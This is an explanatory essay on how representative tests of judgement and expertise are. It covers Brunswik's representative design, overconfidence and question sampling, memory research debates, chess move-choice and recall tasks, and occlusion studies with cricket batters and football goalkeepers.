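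Following people around is slow, so Hammond distinguished two kinds of sampling. In substantive situational sampling, the researcher samples real situations, as Brunswik did. In formal situational sampling, the researcher builds or describes cases that reproduce the statistical properties of real ones, namely the number of cues, their values and distributions, their correlations with each other and their ecological validities. Hammond and colleagues used formal sampling in 1987 with 21 expert highway engineers, who judged the safety of 40 highways from ten cues such as lane width. They took eight cues from official records and two from videotapes, and checked the judgements against seven years of accident rates.

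Formal sampling lets the researcher run the test in the laboratory again, but it loses part of the advantage of random sampling because the cases contain only the cues that somebody thought to list. If an engineer judges a road partly by its skid marks and nobody recorded them, the test will underestimate her skill.

Representative design also takes a lot of preparation, and researchers have mostly skipped it. Dhami and colleagues examined 143 studies of how people weigh cues, 74 of them by researchers in Brunswik's own tradition. Of those 74 studies, 42 used invented cases. The researchers combined the cues factorially in 33 of the 42 and representatively in only 3. None of the researchers in Brunswik's tradition who used a factorial design took even the easy step of removing unrealistic cases. Part of the reason is that the usual statistical analysis works best when the cues are uncorrelated.

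### Does the choice of situations change the results?

Few researchers have directly compared representative and unrepresentative cases, and their results are mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine such studies of how people weigh cues. In one, seven livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when rating invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three when rating photographs of real pigs. However, there were 64 invented pigs and only eight photographs, and a statistical analysis of eight cases could hardly have detected more than a few cues. In another study, students weighed the features of cars differently in representative and unrepresentative cases, but both sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well.

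Research on overconfidence provides clearer evidence. In a typical experiment, people answer questions such as which of two cities has more people, and rate their confidence in each answer. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. The classic finding is that when people say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that much of this overconfidence came from how experimenters chose the questions. Suppose someone is asked which of two American cities is larger and knows only that one has a very busy airport. Among the 50 largest American cities, choosing the city with the airport gives the right answer 60% of the time. They used this percentage, rather than a correlation, as the cue's ecological validity. If she chooses that city and states 60% confidence, she is perfectly calibrated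 over randomly chosen pairs. But an experimenter who likes surprising questions will include too many pairs like Atlanta, which had the busy airport, and Baltimore, which was larger at the time. If the cue works for only 45% of the chosen pairs, the same person giving the same answers appears overconfident by 15 points.

They tested this with German cities:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
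|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |

The selected questions were also much harder, and people are generally more overconfident on hard questions, so difficulty might explain the gap. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tested this by reviewing 130 data sets. On average, overconfidence was pronounced with selected questions and close to zero with representative ones, and the difference remained after they accounted for difficulty. The researchers involved were not neutral, since Juslin and Olsson had already advanced the same explanation and Hoffrage co-wrote both the 1991 study and the review by Dhami and colleagues. Still, 130 data sets provide a lot of evidence, and the explanation relies only on simple arithmetic.

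Winman (1997) found something similar for hindsight bias, the tendency to think one would have known the answer all along. With selected questions, 14 of 20 people showed it, compared with 3 of 20 with representative ones. In visual perception, by contrast, James Cutting and his colleagues found little or no difference between representative and selected material. Sampling seems to matter most where people rely on cues that are usually right and the experimenter has, perhaps unwittingly, collected the exceptions.

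The overconfidence people show on selected questions is still real, and someone at a quiz night full of trick questions will be overconfident there too. But a researcher who uses selected questions to estimate how well people's confidence matches their knowledge in general will get a misleading result.

### How ecological validity came to mean resemblance to practice

Few psychologists now use "ecological validity" as Brunswik did. In the 1970s, psychologists began using it to mean how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, or whether its results hold there. The cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser described the concept in 1976 as a reminder to psychologists that an experiment may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the term for the extent to which participants experience the environment as the researcher assumes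 they do. By his definition, a laboratory could be a suitable place to study how children behave in a strange place. Clinicians who test people with brain injuries often use the term to mean that test scores predict difficulties in daily life.

Hammond complains that psychologists have confused ecological validity, which is a property of cues, with the design of experiments. In the popular sense, more ecological validity is always better, but Brunswik used the term for the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, which a test should reproduce. If grey hair correlates 0.5 with age among the people someone meets, a test in which the correlation is 0.9 or 0.1 is unrepresentative. Hammond also finds it ironic that psychologists who ask for ecological validity are usually asking for some sort of representative design without knowing it.

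Some researchers have tried to make the popular sense more precise by rating tests on how natural and how complex they are. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that neither scale works. They recall a dispute from the 1890s between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills. Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. Mills objected that a cat in a small box can't behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had merely called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concretely wrong with them.

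Complexity is no easier to rate. Vision researchers often use a blurred patch of stripes that a short formula describes completely. They consider it simple, but Holleman and colleagues ask whether it is simpler than a photograph of zebras for the person looking at it. A participant may just find it dull, and the researcher still can't explain much of what happens in the participant's brain.

Holleman and colleagues would rather have researchers name the situation they are interested in. In one study, pairs of people baked a cake together and rarely looked at each other. The researchers said they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues suggest studying attention in specific situations, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, before looking for what these have in common.

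Their criticism of the labels is right, but it doesn't refute more specific complaints. Calling a simulator artificial doesn't tell a designer what to change. A more useful complaint is "This simulator has no radio, and pilots here have to listen to one while landing." A designer can tell from this which landings the test should represent and which feature it gets wrong, and someone can check whether the missing radio matters.

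### The defence of artificial experiments

Hammond reports two main objections to representative design. The first is that it is impossible, or at least difficult. This objection was strong in 1944, but it weakens as recording and simulation improve. For example, researchers can now replay stored radar images to weather forecasters. The second objection is that such design is unnecessary, because psychologists often don't want to generalise beyond the experiment.

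Memory researchers argued about ecological validity for years. In 1978, Neisser opened the first International Conference on Practical Aspects of Memory by attacking a century of laboratory work. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis's *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, he argued that this work had produced few discoveries beyond the obvious, neglected questions of practical importance, and used materials with hardly any counterpart in daily life, such as lists of unrelated words. He also doubted that the results would generalise.

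Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied in the same spirit. They compared studying memory in everyday settings to chemists giving up test tubes to study yeast in bakeries, and to astronomers working with only the naked eye. They thought the everyday approach was the one that had produced no new principles or powerful theories. They agreed that lifelike methods with generalisable results would be ideal, but they valued control more than a lifelike setting.

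The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Kvavilashvili and Ellis point out that Neisser never proposed abandoning the laboratory, and that by 1988 he was praising recent work done there. They also give examples of artificial experiments that were informative about ordinary learning. In 1897, Adolf Jost had people repeat nonsense syllables 24 times. Those who spread the repetitions over twelve days recalled three times as many syllables as those who did them all in three days. Later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice when schoolchildren learned spelling lists and postal workers learned to type postcodes. Studies in natural settings can also give unclear results. If a researcher asks people to post a card next Tuesday and some don't, they may have forgotten, or remembered and not bothered.

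Douglas Mook gave a more general defence of artificial experiments in 1983. He argued that experimenters are often testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, in which case it doesn't matter that the laboratory is unlike anywhere else. An artificial experiment can also show that something *can* happen, even if it rarely does. When experimenters generalise beyond the laboratory, the artificiality sometimes strengthens their case. If handball goalkeepers react faster than other men even to a picture of a ball with no thrower, it would be odd if they lost that advantage in a match.

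This defence works for many experiments, including the factorial melon test when its purpose is to find out which cue the buyer uses. It doesn't help someone who reports a low score on an artificial test as a sign that a person will do badly at work. That person is generalising to practice and needs some reason to think the generalisation holds. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article on experiments about aggression, sensibly argues that whether laboratory results generalise is an empirical question. It adds that surface realism matters less than what participants take the situation to mean. For spaced practice, researchers settled the question by testing the postal workers.

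### Which situations belong to the population?

Representative design requires a random sample but gives no rule for defining the population to sample from. Brunswik faced this problem even with size judgements. Anyone can measure the gap between two leaves or the width of a continent, so sizes as such have no natural range or average. He therefore confined his population to the sizes of things that a particular person attends to. But what people attend to depends on their interests and on what they are doing, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study lacked a precisely defined population. The overconfidence studies solved the problem by stipulating a population. Pairs of large German cities are a clearly defined population, but people rarely compare them in everyday life.

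Hammond answers that researchers need a theory of which variables matter, meaning which would change the result if ignored. Pollsters have such a theory when they balance a sample by age and sex. For rats in mazes, Brunswik proposed that the important variable was how reliably a path leads to food. Relying on such a theory is probably the best anyone can do, but it loses some of the advantage that random sampling seemed to offer, because someone again has to judge which features matter before the test begins.

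The choice can change a score a lot, just as the mix of calm and windy landings did for pilots A and B. Suppose our melon buyer is right 90% of the time at her usual market and 60% of the time at another, where growers turn their melons and the yellow patch is a less reliable cue. Her overall score depends on how much she buys at each. A wholesaler who wants to send her to a third market has little use for that average and needs to know which of the first two markets the third resembles.

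Random sampling can also miss rare situations. If one landing in 500 involves a violent gust just before touchdown, a random sample of 100 landings has about an 82% chance of containing none, and those may be the landings the airline cares about most. Mats Björkman suggested in 1969 that samples should be deliberately biased towards whatever matters most for coping with the world, and K. Anders Ericsson, who studied expert performers, chose situations that reveal the difference between experts and others. An airline could likewise include gusts in half of its test landings. To estimate from the results how a pilot would do over a working year, it would then have to weight each kind of landing by how often it occurs, which it can do only if someone has recorded those frequencies.

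## Building a task that reproduces superior performance

Much of a working day is routine, and an ordinary professional may get through it about as well as an excellent one. If so, a random sample of that day would reveal little about what makes the excellent one better. In 1991, Ericsson and the psychologist Jacqui Smith proposed a way to study this difference, the expert performance approach, in *Prospects and limits of the empirical study of expertise*. Researchers start with people who reliably do something better than others, then look for a task that reproduces their superior performance in a laboratory.

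The approach has three stages. Researchers first capture the performance by building a task that brings it out reliably enough to measure. Next, they trace the mechanisms behind it, for instance by asking people to think aloud or by recording their eye movements. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, describe an experiment that tracked players' eyes as they chose moves. Within about a second, the experts were looking more often than weaker players at the squares that a strong master had rated as relevant. Finally, researchers try to explain how people acquired the skill, by studying how they practised, following them for years or training beginners. The later stages depend on the task, because eye movements can't explain a skill that the task failed to bring out.

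### Why reputation and experience are poor guides

People regarded as experts do not always perform exceptionally, although studying them would be simpler. Researchers often counted someone as an expert if colleagues nominated them or if they had spent more than ten years in the field. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, collects cases in which such people turned out to be unexceptional. When wine experts described wines and tried to tell them apart without seeing the label, they did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers. Highly experienced programmers did not always outperform computer science students at programming tasks, nor did physics professors at Berkeley always outperform students at introductory physics problems.

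One could object that these tests did not measure the experts' skill. The professors may not have solved an introductory problem for thirty years, and their job is largely to find research problems worth solving. Wine experts can usually read the label at work.

A measure is harder to object to when it is the purpose of the work. In *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance*, Ericsson, Perez and colleagues cite a review of doctors who treated patients for heart problems. Patients' survival was lower the longer ago their doctor had graduated, even after correction for other relevant variables. This doesn't show that individual doctors got worse, since recent graduates may have learnt better treatments at medical school. But a researcher looking for the best doctors would probably have been wrong to choose those with the longest careers.

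Supervisors' opinions are not much better. In a large American military project, trained observers watched soldiers do standardised parts of their jobs and checked each action. The soldiers' scores correlated only about 0.2 with their supervisors' ratings. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 56% of the soldiers whom supervisors rate above average would be above average on the hands-on test, compared with 50% by chance. The supervisors may have been rating other things, such as punctuality, but their ratings would still be a poor way to find the most skilled soldiers.

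Ericsson thinks people need a great deal of experience to reach the highest levels, but that most stop improving long before then. Someone learning to type or drive usually becomes good enough in under 50 hours. After that they do it more or less automatically, which makes the way they do it hard to change. Those who keep improving practise deliberately, by picking a particular aspect of their performance and working on it. Two people with twenty years' experience can therefore differ a lot in skill, so a researcher has to measure their performance to find out which is better.

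### From a record of success to a test

To build a task, the researcher first needs a record of superior performance, such as race times, tournament results or patients' survival. A single success isn't enough, and even ten may not be if enough people were trying. If 1,000 investors each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one of them would beat it ten years in a row by luck. That investor might well be famous, but would have no skill for a laboratory task to reproduce.

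The researcher then looks for situations that recur in some form and require these people to act immediately. Chess players almost never meet the same middle-game position twice, but in every game they have to choose a move for the position they face. Crosswind landings recur in the same way. Such situations contain most of what the performer needs, so the researcher doesn't have to recreate the weeks that led up to them. Ericsson also argues that people who can perform on demand in competitions and emergencies should be able to do so in a laboratory.

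Everyone then gets the same situations. Outside the laboratory, musicians choose their own pieces, which makes them hard to compare. The material should also be unfamiliar when the skill consists in finding an answer. For chess, researchers take positions from masters' games that are not publicly available, since a player who had seen the game might remember the move instead of working it out. Ericsson gives three examples of tasks built along these lines:

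| Field | What everyone gets | What they do | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The same positions from masters' games | Choose the best move | How good the chosen move is |
| Typing | The same text | Type as much as possible in a fixed time | How much they type |
| Music | A familiar or unfamiliar piece | Play it, then try to repeat the performance exactly | How much the two performances differ |

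The researcher also needs a defensible standard for scoring. This is easiest for typing, though someone still has to decide how much to deduct for errors. In chess, the researcher could use the move the master played as the standard, but this is risky because masters make mistakes. Chess programs now play at least as well as the best humans, so a researcher can use one to check which move is best and how much worse the others are.

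The musical measure is more indirect. Skilled musicians vary less between the two performances, and Ericsson infers that they have greater control. But a pianist who made the same wrong choices twice would also get an excellent score. The test measures control over a performance, so someone would have to judge its quality separately.

A careless scoring rule can reward a fault. *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) describes a study of people reading X-rays. Those with more expertise recognised more of the abnormal X-rays but also judged more of the normal ones abnormal. If the researchers had counted only the abnormalities people found, someone who called every X-ray abnormal would have got full marks. A defensible score also has to count false alarms, and the researcher has to decide how many are acceptable to avoid missing a tumour.

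Finally, the researcher checks whether the scores separate people whose skill levels are already known. If they don't, the task probably leaves out something important. But scores can easily separate experts from beginners by chance. Suppose she tries 100 yes-or-no questions on 20 experts and 20 beginners, and everyone guesses. If she keeps the 20 questions on which the experts most outscored the beginners, the experts will appear to be about 22 percentage points better on them. The gap would disappear with new experts and beginners, so she needs to check the chosen questions on people whose answers weren't used to choose them.

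### Choosing a chess move

Chess suits this method unusually well because its players already have a precise record. The Elo system gives each tournament player a rating based on results, which puts masters at about 2200 and grandmasters at about 2500. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *D* points, the usual formula for the share of points the stronger player should win is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

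A chess grandmaster rated 2500 should take about 85% of the points against a master rated 2200, counting a draw as half a point. The ratings come entirely from game results, so nobody has to judge how well either of them plays.

Long before Ericsson and Smith described their approach, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose a move. In work published in 1946, he showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they decided what to play. Gobet and Charness report that he compared five grandmasters with five strong but lesser players. The grandmasters chose better moves and decided faster. They did not look further ahead, and they considered about as many positions and candidate moves as the others, but the moves they examined were more relevant.

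Dennis Holding, another psychologist who studied chess, objected that such a small sample may have hidden real differences. The objection is serious because, with five people in each group, a difference must be about two standard deviations, which is very large, for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Later studies that included weaker players did find some differences in how they searched. Charness suggested that players look further ahead as they improve, up to about the level of de Groot's weaker group, and then level off. But he also followed one Canadian player for nine years, from a rating of 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth.

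De Groot's grandmasters looked no further ahead than the other players. If he had followed the popular belief that the best players see furthest ahead, and scored players on how many moves ahead they looked, the grandmasters would have scored no better than the others. The quality of the chosen move is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on a theory of how good players think.

In *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (2005), Han van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers presented the Amsterdam Chess Test, a standardised test that includes choosing moves. Players choose moves in two parallel sets of positions, so a researcher can check whether they do equally well on both. They also predict moves, recall positions, and answer questionnaires about their chess knowledge and motivation. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers gave the test to a representative sample of active players and compared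 the results with criteria based on Elo ratings. They found that the test was very reliable and that its scores predicted those criteria well (high predictive validity).

The correlation between test scores and ratings depends partly on how much the test-takers' ratings vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation is 0.8 in a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points. In a group with half that spread, it would be only about 0.55, even if the test measured each player just as accurately. A test that works well across active players in general may therefore be much less useful to a coach choosing among grandmasters.

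Van der Maas and Wagenmakers also found that scores predicted the criteria better when they accounted for response times, particularly on easy items. Nearly everyone finds the right move in an easy position, but a player who finds it in three seconds is probably stronger than one who needs twenty. A score that counts only correct answers gives both the same credit.

Choosing moves in set positions still isn't quite the same as playing chess. The player doesn't have to prepare an opening, stay alert for five hours or divide the clock time among forty moves. A player given a test position may also suspect that there is something special to find, a hint that nobody gives during a game. And as Hambrick and colleagues pointed out about Go, a skilled player can steer a real game towards familiar positions. Ratings reflect all these abilities, so even a perfect measure of choosing moves would not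 predict ratings perfectly.

### Recalling a chess board

In the most famous chess experiment, De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it on another board rather than choose a move. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, while the weakest player, still a decent tournament player, barely managed 50%. How far players looked ahead had hardly distinguished grandmasters from weaker players, but their memory for a position did so sharply.

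In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained chess masters' superior recall of game positions with the idea of chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. Suppose a board has 25 pieces and short-term memory holds about seven items. Someone who remembers each piece separately can place about seven. A master who sees groups of three or four pieces can place nearly all of them with the same memory capacity.

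To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed players as they put the pieces down. Two pieces probably belonged to the same chunk if a player placed them within two seconds of each other and they were related in a way that matters in chess, such as one defending the other. Simon and a colleague later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

Chase and Simon found that chess masters lost their advantage in recall when the pieces were placed at random, which shows that most of the advantage comes from knowing what chess positions look like rather than from having a better memory in general. Gobet and Simon later pooled 13 studies and found that stronger players recalled slightly more even on random boards, a difference that most of the individual studies had been too small to detect. This fits the theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns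 by accident, and a master knows more patterns to recognise.

The recall test soon spread to other fields. Gobet lists bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball among the fields where experts remember meaningful material better than novices do. The test has clear appeal for researchers because each trial takes a few seconds and anyone can count the correctly placed pieces without knowing how to play chess. It also separates known skill levels very clearly, which is the last check in building a task. But it doesn't resemble anything a chess player has to do during a game, when the board is always in view.

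### The dispute over recall

In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang distinguished between fields in which memorising is an intrinsic task, meaning part of the work itself, and fields in which it is a contrived task that researchers have added. A waiter who takes orders without writing them down has to memorise them, but a chess player doesn't have to memorise the board. Vicente and Wang argued that existing theories of expert memory could not adequately explain why people are good at a contrived task.

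They proposed the constraint attunement hypothesis instead. They used "constraints" to mean relationships in the material that matter for the goals of the field, such as which pawns shelter the king. Experts who pay attention to these relationships can use them to organise what they see. The more of these relationships the material contains, the larger the experts' advantage can be. A completely random board has none, so experts should have no advantage on it.

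Simon and Gobet replied that this was no mystery, because players learn patterns they need for choosing moves and can use the same patterns when a psychologist asks them to reconstruct a position. To support this, they described CHREST, a computer model of chess memory that learns chunks by scanning a database of games. With about 300,000 nodes, the model recalled 85% of a position, compared with about 90% for a master. Simon and Gobet also objected that Vicente and Wang's hypothesis doesn't explain how memory works, so it can't predict, for example, what happens when players see the board for a minute instead of five seconds.

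Ericsson, Vimla Patel and Walter Kintsch gave a similar reply based on a different theory. They argued that experts develop ways of storing and retrieving information to meet the demands of their normal work, and that these carry over to contrived memory tests. Vicente (2000) answered both replies in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis* and noted that they also denied that the hypothesis was new.

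Researchers usually make a random chess board by shuffling the positions of the pieces from a real game. Vicente and Wang suggested choosing the pieces at random as well, and predicted that skill would then make no difference to recall, which was easy to test. In *The role of constraints in expert memory*, Gobet and Andrew Waters report testing 36 players, from amateurs to grandmasters, on positions randomised in various ways. The stronger players recalled more even when both the pieces and their positions were random. Gobet wasn't neutral, as he had helped to develop the rival theory, but Vicente and Wang had proposed this test themselves. They could still argue that such boards aren't completely random, for instance because two pieces can't share a square. Simon and Gobet anticipated this answer, and objected that a hypothesis is hard to test if its defenders can redefine constraints after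 seeing the results.

Simon and Gobet seem to have the stronger argument about memory, but someone who wants to test chess players can still accept Vicente and Wang's distinction. Neither reply to Vicente and Wang depends on recall being part of chess. Simon and Gobet explain recall as a by-product of learning to play, and Ericsson and his co-authors call recall tests unrepresentative.

### What a recall score measures

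The recall test is quite a good measure of how many chess patterns someone knows. In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang tested 79 players on chess knowledge, fluid intelligence and memory for positions. Players who knew more about chess remembered positions better, even after controlling for experience. They think this knowledge includes concepts as well as familiar patterns, which would make recall a sign of understanding too.

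Recall of chess positions is informative about skill even among beginners. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which novices recalled more pieces from real positions than from nonsense ones. Those with higher estimated ratings recalled the real positions more accurately. However, the ratings were also related to scores on a non-chess test of visual working memory.

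A recall score does not show whether someone can use the patterns to play well. CHUMP, a model related to CHREST, learns patterns in the same way and associates moves with them, but it plays weak chess because it can't search ahead. A person could have the same problem, or could recognise the right plan and then miscalculate an exchange of pieces. A recall test could also underestimate a master with a failing short-term memory, who might still choose excellent moves because the board stays in front of her during a game.

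People can also train memory for its own sake. Simon and Gobet mention two people who practised almost daily for two years and learnt to memorise more than 80 digits, heard at one per second. If a chess club selected players by their recall scores, applicants could start memorising boards, and the scores would gradually become worse evidence of how well they play. If the club tested applicants on choosing moves instead, practising for the test would make them better at chess.

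Ericsson and Ward (2007), in *Capturing the Naturally Occurring Superior Performance of Experts in the Laboratory*, complain that researchers have tended to study basic processes such as memory and categorisation instead of the highest levels of achievement. In chess, a researcher can avoid this by making move choice the main test and using recall to investigate how players choose. De Groot used both tasks, and the recall results helped to explain how grandmasters could find better moves without looking further ahead.

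### Fields and achievements that the method leaves out

Some fields have no agreed best answer to score against. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* mentions experts who disagree about whether to buy or sell the same stock. In one study, expert auditors disagreed with each other more than less experienced auditors did. Scoring each auditor against the majority would measure conformity, and an auditor who noticed a fraud that everyone else had missed would lose marks.

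Waiting for the outcome avoids this problem but can take years. Suppose one psychotherapist helps 60% of her patients and another helps 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need results from about 390 patients per therapist. If each therapist takes on 50 new patients a year, collecting those results would take nearly eight years.

Ericsson accepts this limit. He thinks researchers can fully understand excellence only in fields where experts repeatedly do objectively better on the activities that define the field. That is reasonable, since a task can't reproduce a superiority that nobody has found. But failing to find one doesn't show that everyone in the field is equally skilled. One therapist may be much better than another even if nobody has studied enough of their patients to notice.

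Rare and creative achievements are also difficult to capture. A scientist might have one outstanding idea in ten years, or roughly 20,000 working hours. Even if the idea were equally likely to come at any point in those hours, a two-hour session would have a one in 10,000 chance of catching it. Ideas may depend on months of reading and failed attempts, and a task that demands immediate action leaves these out. A researcher can test parts of the work, such as spotting a flaw in an experiment, but someone could be very good at that and never have an original idea.

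The method has a different problem even in fields that suit it. Situations chosen because experts excel in them are not a random sample of the work, so the results can't be read as a measure of how well people usually do. Consider three doctors, with invented figures, who each see 950 routine cases and 50 hard ones:

| | Correct on routine cases | Correct on hard cases | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
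| Doctor A | 98% | 80% | 97.1% |
| Doctor B | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Doctor C | 94% | 85% | 93.6% |

A test made up of hard cases would show that doctor A is twice as good at them as doctor B. It would also rank doctor C first, though she makes the most mistakes over the year because she is careless with easy cases. A hospital that wants someone to take over its most difficult patients should probably still choose C. If it wants a doctor for an ordinary clinic, it should choose A, but the test would show this only if it included routine cases.

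People may also try harder in a test than at work. Ericsson and colleagues cite research that distinguishes maximal performance during a test from average performance on the job. A doctor who knows a researcher is scoring her may check every X-ray twice, which she might not do during an ordinary shift. Adding routine cases to the test would not remove this difference.

The American military project was designed only to find out whether recruits would become acceptable at their jobs. The researchers chose representative and important parts of each job, whether or not the best people excelled at them. A comparable test for a secretary might include word processing, filing and completing a form. Overall, soldiers' scores on the hands-on tests rose little after their first year. They may have stopped improving, but because the tests mostly covered standard procedures, they could also have kept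 getting better at handling emergencies without raising their scores.

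## Which features of the real situation a test must keep

After finding a situation that brings out superior performance, researchers must decide how much of it to reproduce in a test. Fast ball sports are useful for studying this because researchers can vary what players see independently of how they respond. A cricket batter can watch a live bowler or a film of one, and can respond by naming a direction or swinging a bat. If skilled batters lose much of their advantage when only one of these features changes, they were probably relying on that feature.

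### Film occlusion tests

In fast sports, players learn to predict the ball's flight from the opponent's movements, because those who wait to see it often respond too late. Researchers measure this skill with a method called temporal occlusion, in which they film an opponent from the player's point of view, stop the film at a chosen moment, and ask where the ball will go. *Sensitivity to fine-grained and coarse visual information* (2009) used this method with skilled tennis players, stopping films of serves 320 or 160 milliseconds before the racket hit the ball, at impact, or 160 milliseconds after it.

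Using several stopping points helps researchers find out when the useful information appears. Here are some invented results for serves that go left or right equally often:

| Film stops | Skilled players correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| 320 ms before impact | 50% | 50% |
| 160 ms before impact | 54% | 50% |
| At impact | 68% | 53% |
| 160 ms after impact | 90% | 80% |

Nobody has seen the ball's flight at impact, so the skilled players' 68% accuracy must have come from something earlier, such as the server's arm. They gained 14 points in the last 160 milliseconds before impact, compared with 3 for the novices, so they were probably better at using what they saw in that period. Each player has to judge many serves, because someone who guesses on 20 serves has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right.

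Film tests are easy to standardise, but the picture is flat, no ball reaches the player, and players usually answer by speaking or pressing a button. *The influence of visual blur on the return of serve within tennis* reports that players in the tennis study answered after a delay.

Researchers can also block a player's view on a real pitch. *An event related visual occlusion method* describes goggles for doing this with cricket batters. A plate in the ground registers one of the bowler's last footfalls. The ball leaves the bowler's hand a consistent time later, so the goggles can block the batter's view at a chosen moment around release. The batter still watches a real bowler run in and faces a real ball.

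### Speaking, stepping and batting

Mann, Abernethy and Farrow (2010), in *Action specificity increases anticipatory performance and the expert advantage*, used occlusion with live bowlers and varied only how batters responded. Skilled and novice batters predicted the direction of each ball in four ways: by saying it, by moving only their lower body, by moving their whole body without a bat, or by playing their usual stroke with a bat. The researchers balanced the order of the responses so that practice and tiredness would not favour any of them.

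The skilled batters predicted better the closer their response came to batting, whether they had seen none of the ball's flight or only the start of it. They did better when they responded by moving their lower body than by speaking, and better with a bat than when they made the same movement without one. The novices did not improve in the same way. A test with spoken answers would therefore have underestimated both how well the skilled batters could predict and how much better they were than the novices.

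The evidence for the period before ball flight is less consistent. In 2003, Farrow and Abernethy found that tennis players predicted serves better when they tried to return them than when they gave their prediction aloud, but only if they had seen some of the ball's flight. The occlusion in that experiment was less precisely timed, which may have hidden a small effect.

### Penalties on film and on the pitch

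In *Examination of gaze behaviors under in situ and video simulation task constraints*, Dicks, Button and Davids (2010) varied the setting as well as the response. Eight experienced football goalkeepers faced penalties from the same kicker in five conditions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When no real save was possible, the researchers counted a response as a save if the goalkeeper had chosen the right part of the goal by the time the ball crossed the line.

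| Condition | Average saves out of 15 | Share of time looking at the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Film, spoken answer | 9.4 | 19% |
| Film, joystick | 9.6 | 21% |
| Pitch, spoken answer | 11.3 | 30% |
| Pitch, side step with arms towards the ball | 13.0 | 31% |
| Pitch, real save | 14.3 | 42% |

The goalkeepers made significantly more saves when they moved on the pitch than in either film condition. But we can't tell from the number of saves how much the response mattered, because the conditions also differed in other ways. The film stopped 120 milliseconds after the kick, while on the pitch the goalkeepers saw much more of the ball's flight, which lasted nearly 600 milliseconds. They had usually started moving before the kick, but could still correct themselves. The kicker also aimed at different targets in the real-save condition, to protect the goalkeepers and the eye tracker.

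The gaze results are better evidence because they cover the same period in every condition, from two seconds before the kick to 120 milliseconds after it. Goalkeepers looked at the ball longer when they had to make a real save than in any other condition. They looked at the kicker's non-kicking leg for 12% of the time when making real saves, compared with 20% when giving spoken responses to film. In an earlier film study, more successful goalkeepers had looked at that leg for longer than less successful ones. A coach who relied on that study might teach goalkeepers to watch the leg, although the goalkeepers here watched it less when making real saves.

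Even on the pitch, the researchers had trouble separating speaking from moving. In pilot tests, goalkeepers told to stand still and speak kept moving towards where they expected the ball to go, so the researchers had to use a chinrest to stop them. The chinrest might have affected where these goalkeepers looked, but it can't explain the whole difference, since the goalkeepers who stepped sideways had no chinrest and still looked at the ball only 31% of the time.

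These figures are imprecise because the experiment had eight goalkeepers and some gaze data were missing for three of the conditions. It also had no novices, so it doesn't show that experts have a larger advantage on the pitch.

### The expert advantage across many studies

Dicks and colleagues report that a 2007 meta-analysis of perceptual and cognitive skill in sport, led by a different Mann from the cricket study, found that experts' advantage over less skilled players was clearer in natural settings than on film. Travassos, Araujo and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise effects on decision-making in sport are constrained by requisite response behaviours*, pooled 111 effect sizes from studies with 882 participants, with measures ranging from what players said to how accurately they moved. The expert advantage was more apparent when players performed real sporting actions, and when they did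 so in the real setting.

This pattern fits the cricket experiment, but when researchers measure movement, some of the experts' extra advantage may come from better hitting rather than better decisions. Someone who has spent years learning to bat will hit the ball better than a novice even if both read the bowler equally well. The cricket experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers compared how well batters predicted the ball's direction. The pooled studies probably also differed in ways other than the setting and response, such as the sport and the strength of the players.

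### Why the response might matter

Some researchers explain these results with David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory that the brain processes vision through two pathways. In this theory, the ventral stream is mainly responsible for recognising and judging objects, and the dorsal stream for guiding movement. A test in which players watch a film and answer aloud would then mostly test the ventral stream, while a batter in a match needs both.

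Dicks and colleagues support this with an experiment on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a shaft's apparent length depends on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. People looked more at the ends when they estimated the shaft's length and more at the middle when they grasped it. But this difference in gaze doesn't prove that different pathways caused it. *The influence of visual blur on the return of serve within tennis* mentions that the two pathways may exchange a lot of information.

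Another explanation comes from ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson and think perceiving and acting form one loop. A goalkeeper who moves sees the ball from a new angle, and can use what he sees to adjust the movement. A film breaks this loop because it doesn't change when he moves a joystick. Some researchers in related traditions go further. *How Enaction and Ecological Approaches Can Contribute to Sports and Skill Learning* (Avilés, Navia and colleagues, 2020) argues that learners can get the information they need by acting, without mental representations. The problem with film doesn't depend on that claim.

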